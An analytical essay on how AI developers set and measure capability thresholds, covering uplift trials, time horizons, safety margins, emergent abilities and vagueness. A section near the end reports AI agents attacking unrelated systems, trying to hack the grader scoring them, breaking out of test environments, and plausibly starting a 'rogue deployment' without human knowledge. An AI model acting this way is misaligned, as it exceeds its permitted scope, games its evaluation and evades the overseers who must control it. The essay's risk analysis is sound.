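Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for significance), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they also pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

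The top of that range matters most for a threshold. The models of mid-2025 probably did not increase a novice's success on a typical laboratory task by more than a factor of about 2.6. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether an increase of that size would count as "significant" help.

The result may not hold for later models. Participants struggled to get useful help with DNA assembly, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis. The novices may also have used the models less well than a determined attacker would. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

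The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to obtain their own materials or join the tasks into one continuous process. So even a large benefit from the model would not have shown that a novice could use it to carry out the whole project.

Trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. A company that waited for such a trial would be making decisions about a model using evidence from an older one.

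### Why AI research ability is getting harder to measure

Trials are quicker in AI research, where people do most of the work on a computer. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

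This effect is clearer than the biology trial's, but both groups had a model, so the figure shows what the newer model adds to the older one, not what AI adds to unaided work. It also comes from a single task with an easily measured result. Time is becoming a worse measure too, because many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out.

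METR's better-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do each one. A model has a 50 percent time horizon of five hours if it succeeds on about half the tasks that take those people five hours.

METR updated this work on November 20, 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results from a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The METR post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

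One reason is saturation. When a model solves nearly every task in a suite, the results give only a lower bound on its ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described METR's earlier suite as nearly saturated by March 2026. METR, where Cotra works, estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated.

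Harder tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For 50 month-long tasks of 160 hours each, the attempts would take 16,000 hours and cost at least five million dollars. If horizons double every four months, models would go from 32-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks in about nine months.

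METR therefore estimates most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's earlier data, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around models' horizons by 14 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are thus much better at showing how fast models improve than how capable a given model is, but a threshold depends on a given model's capability.

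A harder problem is that automatically checkable tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which idea to pursue. METR's new suite includes a few tasks that require this kind of judgment. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at judgment tasks too. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Because the suite has so few tasks of this kind, METR cannot easily predict how quickly models will get better at them.

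Agents also appear to do worse on real work than the headline horizon suggests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve inference, the running of trained models. If the horizon is the task length at which agents succeed about half the time, it is a few hours on OpenAI's own research tasks and about 40 hours on METR's suite. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that a company could get very different answers about an AI R&D threshold depending on which set it used.

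### Safety margins

Since any measurement can be wrong, a company that wants to act by the time a model reaches the threshold has to respond to test results somewhat below it. The margin depends on the test error and on how much models may improve before the next test.

Suppose first that test errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and are as likely to be too high as too low. If the company acts only when the measured score reaches the threshold, it will miss a model exactly at the threshold half the time. If it acts at 1.64 standard deviations below the threshold, it will miss that model only about 5 percent of the time. With a threshold of 60 and a test whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, it would have to act at about 44.

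Progress between tests adds to this. If ability doubles every four months and the company tests every six, ability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model just under the threshold today could have a successor well past it before the next test. Testing every three months would reduce this factor to about 1.7. With the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, six months of progress would multiply ability by about 3.2.

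To see both effects together, imagine a company that sets a threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. Suppose one standard deviation of test error is a factor of two, which gives an interval about as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. Then:

- The margin for test error is 2^1.64, or about 3.1.
- The margin for six months of progress is about 2.8.
- The combined margin is 3.1 × 2.8, or about 8.8.

The company would have to act when a model's measured horizon reached 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5 hours. A factor of 8.8 is a little more than three doublings, or about a year of progress. Claude Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about five hours, would already have triggered the response. The calculation is cautious because it assumes that a large test error and a full six months of progress occur together, but it shows how far poor measurement and fast progress can push the point of action below the threshold.

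Companies use margins, though they usually do not publish the numbers. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. If progress makes its "safety buffer" too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely but does not automatically add safeguards. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level, it may adjust the threshold. METR also looked ahead when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extending existing trends by six months to put an upper limit on the risk from further development, since some dangers could arise inside a company before it released a model.

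The 1.64 figure covers only random error, which testers can reduce by adding tasks. A consistent bias, such as weak elicitation, can also make every score too low. Adding tasks does not fix that bias, so a company has to estimate it and add it to the margin separately.

The other weakness is the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that models went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress may therefore speed up or slow down as models approach a threshold. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but the best models had reached about 40 hours by November.

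### Acting on proof or on doubt

The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 40 hours, the tests would have neither shown that the model had crossed it nor ruled that out. Whether the company should act then depends on where it places the burden of proof. It can act only when testers show that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can act unless they rule that out. Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach.

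The next table shows how often a company would act under each rule if test errors are normally distributed. "SD" is one standard deviation of test error. A company that demands proof acts when the score is at least 1.64 SD above the threshold, and one that acts on doubt acts when the score is 1.64 SD below the threshold or higher. The table does not account for progress between tests.

| Model's true ability | Acts only on proof | Acts at the threshold | Acts unless ruled out |
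|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD below threshold | under 1% | 2% | 36% |
| 1 SD below | under 1% | 16% | 74% |
| At threshold | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 SD above | 26% | 84% | over 99% |
| 2 SD above | 64% | 98% | over 99% |

If a company restricts a model only when tests prove it is above the threshold, it will miss a model one standard deviation above the threshold about three times in four. If it restricts a model whenever the tests leave doubt, it will almost never miss that model, but it will also restrict a model one standard deviation below the threshold about three times in four. Only better tests can reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

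A missed crossing can do far more harm than a false alarm. If a company fails to detect that a model has crossed the threshold, it may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards or leave the weights open to theft, and it cannot take back weights that someone has copied. Thousands of people could die. A false alarm leads the company to spend money on security it does not yet need, delay a product, or block biologists and security researchers with legitimate questions. Frequent false alarms could also make staff take the threshold less seriously.

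Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Acting is worthwhile when p times the harm from a missed crossing is greater than (1 − p) times the harm from a false alarm. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the company should act when p is above 50 percent. If a missed crossing is 50 times as harmful, it should act when p is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. For catastrophic risks, this favors acting even when the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

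The case for acting is strongest when a false alarm would do little harm, as with a filter that blocks a narrow set of questions about weapons. Halting the model's development after a false alarm would do far more harm, so it requires a higher probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

The two rules also give companies different incentives to test well. A company that acts only on proof has little commercial reason to improve weak tests, because they let it carry on as before. If it instead acts on doubt, good tests can spare it an unnecessary restriction, but only as long as better tests are possible. Once models saturate the tests that could have ruled out a crossing, every new model falls under the stricter rules, even those well below the threshold.

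## Whether danger rises suddenly or gradually as models improve

A threshold marks a real boundary only if danger rises steeply near it. That depends on how a model's abilities grow with scale (the computing power and data used to train it) and how the possible harm grows with those abilities. A steep rise in either can make danger jump. A slightly larger model might suddenly gain a new ability, or a slight improvement in an existing ability might suddenly be enough for an attack to succeed.

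The rate at which expected harm grows with scale equals the rate at which ability grows with scale multiplied by the rate at which expected harm grows with ability. If 1 percent more scale brings 2 percent more ability, and 1 percent more ability brings 10 percent more expected harm, then 1 percent more scale brings about 20 percent more expected harm. For the same reason, a leap in an ability that no attacker needs does not increase danger.

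### Long tasks and small errors

Most attacks and research projects take many steps, and a single failure can ruin the whole effort. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. The table applies this to a task of 50 steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
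|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

For someone who needs a model to get all 50 steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the chance of completing the task by more than 100, even though it would look like a modest gain on a test of individual steps.

Tests of whole operations can therefore make progress look abrupt. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a 32-step simulated cyberattack called "The Last Ones". According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in at least one of ten attempts. By the same formula, raising a model's success rate per step from 90 to 95 percent raises its chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts from 29 to 88 percent.

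However, even if a model's chance of success rises steeply with ability, the rise can take a long time. To go from a 10 percent to a 90 percent chance on the 50-step task, a model has to cut its error rate per step from about 4.5 percent to 0.2 percent, a 21-fold reduction. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can finish half the time. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, the rise would take about 16 months, and a company that tested every six months would test at least twice during it. *State of play of AI progress* argues for gradual change, and its prediction that many tasks that worked 1 to 5 percent of the time will become 95 percent reliable within a few years is compatible with the steep curve in the table.

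Real tasks also depart from the formula because a model can retry steps that fail. If a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, noticing each failure and retrying once raises that rate to 99 percent, and its chance of completing the 50-step task from 0.5 to 61 percent. Learning to check its own work could produce a jump even if the model got no better at the individual steps. This matters most in hacking, where an attacker usually finds out quickly whether something worked, and less in laboratory work, where a mistake may not show for days.

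Reliability falls more gradually with task length than a constant error rate would imply, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. METR publishes an 80 percent time horizon as well as a 50 percent one, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 percent figure more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. If errors were equally likely at every step, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, a ratio of roughly one to ten.

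### The last obstacle to an attack

Danger can also rise suddenly when a model removes an attacker's main obstacle. Suppose a biological attack has five stages, and a novice has an 80 percent chance of managing each of four stages but only a 1 percent chance at the fifth. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.8⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.4 percent. Raising the chance at the fifth stage to 80 percent would increase the overall chance to about 33 percent, whereas making success certain at one of the easier stages would increase it only to about 0.5 percent.

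Now suppose that two of the stages each have a 1 percent chance of success. The overall chance is about 0.005 percent, and a model that solves one of them raises it only to 0.4 percent. Almost all of the increase in danger comes from solving the second. A study that finds little effect on overall success is therefore weak evidence that the next model will have little effect, unless it also shows which obstacles remain. The uplift trial with 153 novices was informative partly because it measured success at individual steps as well as overall.

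Danger can rise suddenly only if a model can remove the remaining obstacle to causing harm. A model can provide expert advice but not fissile material, so a much better model may change little if the missing item is physical.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons when it can replace a scarce specialist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the earlier wording covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The new wording is closer to a natural boundary because replacing a missing specialist would remove an obstacle, whereas help comes in degrees. But Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift to these attackers without meeting the new threshold, so models can evidently become a good deal more useful to an attacker before they reach it.

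### Feedback in AI research

Better models can speed up the AI research that produces the next models. This could lead to ever faster progress if AI adds research effort faster than improvements become harder to find. Improvements become harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy ones first.

The returns to research, written r, measure which effect is stronger. If doubling total research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software exactly once, r is 1. If it doubles efficiency twice, r is 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this measure to AI in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). It comes from a standard economic model of innovation:

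rate of software improvement = R^λ × A^(1−β), and r = λ/β

Here A is the current efficiency of the software and R is research effort. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort, and that there is no duplication (λ = 1). If the first doubling takes 12 months, then:

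- With r = 2, the next doublings take 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months and so on. The formula reaches infinity after about 41 months, though in reality something else would run out first.
- With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months.
- With r = 0.5, the next doublings take 24 months and 48 months, and progress fizzles out.

An r of 1 is a natural threshold in a strict sense, because progress behaves differently above and below it. But estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

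Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made one estimate of r from OpenAI's growth. The company's spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency had improved about threefold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96. Estimates based on the number of published papers were above 1 but had very wide ranges. All these estimates assume that more AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill allowed for a shortage of computing power, every estimate fell to a third of its value, below 1.

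*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress as accelerating by itself only if the returns on both capability and efficiency are above 1. Capability has to improve so that AI can do more kinds of research task, or the tasks that only humans can do will limit progress. Efficiency, the work AI does per unit of computing power, has to improve too, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread ever more thinly. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49 percent does not reflect the shortage that pushed Ho and Whitfill's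 estimates below 1.

A third approach estimates how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so meeting that condition would have required about a ninefold rise in productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or 9 percent per point, and even that is probably too high. However, the effect per point appears to be growing, so the condition could be met later.

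Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there. AI may help most with problems whose solutions are easy to check, and some of these leave little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50 percent efficiency can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) likewise warns that gains over a few generations of models do not imply sustained acceleration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers have counted as better algorithms may be better data, or methods that help only with more computing power, and that automated researchers might find the data or computing power hard to supply.

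A large jump is still possible with limited computing power. In one formula discussed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, unlimited superhuman researchers with today's computing power would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, well past the doubling in Anthropic's AI R&D threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten.

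AI development has recently accelerated, but it is unclear whether the acceleration will sustain itself. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes significant uncertainty about the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate r. A doubling is also compatible with an r below 1, since AI can speed up research for a time even if the effect later fades.

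### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a company might get no warning before a model had one.

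In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and scores only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 60 to 90 percent, the share of answers it gets right jumps from 0.6 to 35 percent. Scoring each digit separately would show steady progress. Small tests also make progress look more sudden, because a test of 100 questions can hardly distinguish a success rate of 0.6 percent from zero.

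This is the same arithmetic as in the 50-step task. If the goal is to measure what a model has learned, the jump is an artifact, because partial progress counts as learning. But an attacker may gain nothing from an exploit that almost works. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reason to think that underlying skills improve smoothly, but smoothly improving skills can still produce a sudden rise in harm. Based on their argument, a company can get warning by scoring the separate steps of a task before any model can complete the whole.

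Later work tried to predict test scores from the resources used in training. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of science questions, they measured the probability a model gave the correct answer out of everything it might write. For about 90 percent of questions, that probability had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. The share fell to about 40 percent when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

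A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. A model that gives the correct option a 30 percent probability will choose it if the other three have 25, 25 and 20 percent, but not if one of them has 40 percent. To predict the score, researchers therefore also have to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers.

Averages over many questions are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports 130 training experiments in which accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve is −log(Q) = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is computing power, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. Predictions from smaller models for models with up to 6.7 times as much computing power were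 off by about 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error, on school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points.

The result is good evidence against frequent surprises, but when fitting the curves, Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy. The equation is therefore better at predicting how an ability grows than when it first appears, though the first appearance matters most for a threshold. The models were also far smaller than frontier ones, and the experiments covered only pretraining, the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after that stage but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

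Individual models can also depart from a smooth trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The models were two months apart, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times if the new trend line started from Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it started from Opus 4.6. A reader's comment on the piece quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the older trend. Even if the long-run trend is smooth, a single model can therefore exceed a safety margin that a company based on the average pace.

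### Defenders improve too

Harm depends on what both attackers and defenders can do, and both can use better models. Suppose a new model lets attackers find 1,000 flaws a year in widely used software instead of 100. If defenders still fix 90 percent of flaws in time, the number left to exploit rises from 10 to 100. To keep it at 10, defenders would have to fix 99 percent.

Harm rises gradually, or not at all, as long as defenders keep up. It can jump if attackers get a model first, or if defenders find software flaws much faster than they can repair them. Biology is less favorable to defenders. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

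### Why equally capable models can differ in danger

Both curves describe a model only by its abilities, but several incidents in 2026 show how much else matters. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

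Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Breaking in took considerable hacking ability, but that ability would have done no damage outside the test if the connection had been closed or the models had been more cautious.

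The expected harm from a model is roughly the damage it is able to do, multiplied by the chance that it tries and the chance that containment fails. Suppose two models have the same abilities and containment, but one attempts something harmful in 1 run out of 10 and the other in 1 out of 1,000. By this estimate, the first is 100 times as dangerous, even though both would get the same score on a capability test.

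Anthropic's risk ratings reflect these other factors. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company also raised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a misuse filter, although the models' capabilities had not changed. METR's first Frontier Risk Report was similarly broad, studying capabilities, alignment and monitoring together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge.

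Amodei argues that capability still matters a great deal, because a swarm as misaligned as the one in the OpenAI incident but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His argument does not depend on this timing, which is his personal judgment. Capability limits how much damage a model can do, while alignment and containment affect how likely that damage is.

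If this is right, a capability threshold is better at identifying safe models than dangerous ones. Well below it, a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were badly misaligned and nobody contained it. Above it, the developer needs evidence about alignment and containment to judge how dangerous the model is. Amodei's comparison holds misalignment constant while capability grows. Developers could reduce misalignment in the meantime, which is why he wants to slow progress and use the time for safety work. But a model that is better at hacking is also better at escaping a test environment, so greater capability can weaken containment as well as increase the possible damage.

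### Which domains have a natural threshold

Novel biological weapons are the best candidate for a sudden rise in danger. Anthropic assumes that well-funded teams lack only a rare kind of specialist. If so, a model that could replace that specialist would suddenly increase the danger. But the assumption may be wrong, since such a team might also fail at production or testing.

The threshold for known biological weapons is less distinct because the possible attackers vary more. One novice may lack technical advice, another laboratory skill and a third money. Each might overcome their last obstacle with help from a model of a different ability, so danger would rise gradually, in many small jumps. It could still rise sharply at some point if most novices are stuck at the same stage, but only studies of whole attack sequences can show whether they are.

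In cyberattacks, the most plausible threshold is near full automation. A person who has to do 10 percent of the work in each operation can run ten operations in the time one used to take. At 1 percent, the person can run 100, and at zero, only computing power and the supply of targets limit the number. There is no comparable jump in danger at lower levels of ability, because targets range from neglected home routers to well-defended banks and defenders keep improving.

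By the same arithmetic, full automation is too late a threshold for AI research, because a company whose models do 90 percent of the work could already be moving much faster. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The natural threshold is the point where r passes 1, but no test of a model alone can locate it, because r also depends on computing power and on how hard new ideas are to find. Anthropic's threshold comes closest, because it depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled and seems likely to keep increasing. Faster AI research would not necessarily bring the other dangers closer at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow, easily checked tasks than in abilities that matter across the wider economy.

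Loss of control has no natural threshold in capability alone. The ability to evade monitoring might come close to one, but only for a particular monitoring system, and a company can improve that system or give the model less access.

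## Whether a partly arbitrary line is still worth drawing

If danger rises gradually, no threshold seems to be in the right place, because improving a safe model by 2 percent would hardly make it dangerous. Applied repeatedly, the same reasoning implies that the model would stay safe however much it improved. Yet 35 such improvements double a model's ability (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2), and 350 multiply it by about 1,000. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, as in METR's November update, each 2 percent improvement takes about three days.

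This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The name comes from *soros*, Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. The argument works equally well in reverse. If a model that can guide a novice through a biological attack is dangerous, and removing 2 percent of a dangerous model's ability never makes it safe, then a model that can barely write a sentence is dangerous too. Together, the two directions imply that every model is both safe and dangerous, so the reasoning must contain a mistake.

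### What vagueness implies about a threshold

Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, names supervaluationism, the degree theory and the epistemic theory among the most popular answers.

According to the epistemic theory, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, one of the 35 steps turns a safe model into a dangerous one. Even supporters admit that this is hard to believe. They also argue that when knowledge is inexact, people can know that something is on one side of a boundary only if very similar things are on that side too. A company could then know that a model is safe only if a slightly more capable model would also be safe. This is a reason to keep a safety margin even if the tests measure ability perfectly.

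Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Take "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Suppose a reasonable reader could set the cut-off anywhere from a doubling of a novice's chance of success to a tenfold increase. A model that raises the chance by a tenth is below the cut-off on every reading, one that raises it fiftyfold is above it on every reading, and one that raises it fivefold is a borderline case. Every reading has a cut-off, so it is true that some small step crosses the line, even though which step it is depends on the reading.

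In the degree theory, a statement can be partly true. If "this model is safe" goes from completely true to completely false over 35 equal steps, each step makes it about 3 percentage points less true. The claim "if this model is safe, so is the next" is then about 97 percent true at every step, which explains why nobody objects to it. But the small losses add up over the 35 steps, so the conclusion that the last model is safe is completely false.

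All three theories accept that some cases are clear. A language model from 2018 was not dangerous, and one that could reliably take a novice through every stage of an attack would be, no matter how many models in between are hard to classify. The theories differ on whether a company discovers a threshold or chooses one. In practice it mostly has to choose, but only within limits. Similarly, a legislature could reasonably set the voting age at 17 or 19 instead of 18, but not at 5 or 40.

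Real borderline cases involve both vague wording and missing evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where it can no longer use its tests to make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Better trials could provide some of the missing evidence, but someone would still have to decide how much help is "significant", preferably before seeing the results.

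The small-steps argument also has a practical form, which a theory of language does not resolve. Dorothy Edgington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dieter who does not care about the difference one chocolate will make, and an unwelcome task that could always just as well wait until tomorrow. A company that decides on one model at a time is in a similar position. Suppose that 35 steps raise expected deaths from 10 a year to 3,510. The average step then adds 100 deaths a year, even if no one can say when the model became "dangerous". But each release has immediate benefits and an added risk that is hard to measure, so a company that judges every step separately may never find a reason to stop.

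Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect when Anthropic moved away from thresholds that could halt development. In this effect, danger increases slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. A line creates such a moment, even if its exact position is arbitrary.

### What a sharp line offers

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule attaches a fixed result to particular facts, as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour does (Korobkin 2000, *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*). A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves more of the judgment until later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because each driver has to decide what is reasonable and a court may have to decide again. People are also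 more likely to do what the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. Driving at 66 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 64, but the driver and the police can both tell which is legal.

The voting age is also partly arbitrary, since some 17-year-olds know more about politics than most adults do. Having officials judge each person's competence would be more accurate, but officials can abuse that discretion. In some US states, they applied literacy tests selectively to keep Black citizens from voting. A crude line can be better than a subtle standard when the person applying the standard has an interest in the result, as a company does when it judges its own models.

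Kaplow's comparison of the effort that rules and standards require supports capability thresholds less well than it supports speed limits. One speed limit guides millions of drivers, which easily justifies the effort of writing it. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, and the technology changes so quickly that any rule soon needs rewriting. Judged by effort alone, a standard might suit frontier AI better. But under a voluntary standard, the developer judges its own conduct, without the independence of a court. The main reason to draw a line is therefore to limit the company's discretion.

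A line can also help independent parties coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better than many others, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such solutions focal points and found them in war as well. Two enemies can both observe "no poison gas" without discussing it. They could not do the same with "some gas", because they would have to agree on how much, where and against whom.

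Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would work somewhat like this, and that when a model reached one, the company could use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In February it reported that this had mostly failed. It had found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and its own uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one weakened its case to outsiders. Schelling's reasoning may explain this, since rivals cannot easily see each other cross a line defined by the words "significantly help". They could more easily see a model exceed a fixed amount of training computation or complete a particular simulated attack, but such a line may be a poor guide to danger. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness over safety, so a clearer line might not have been enough.

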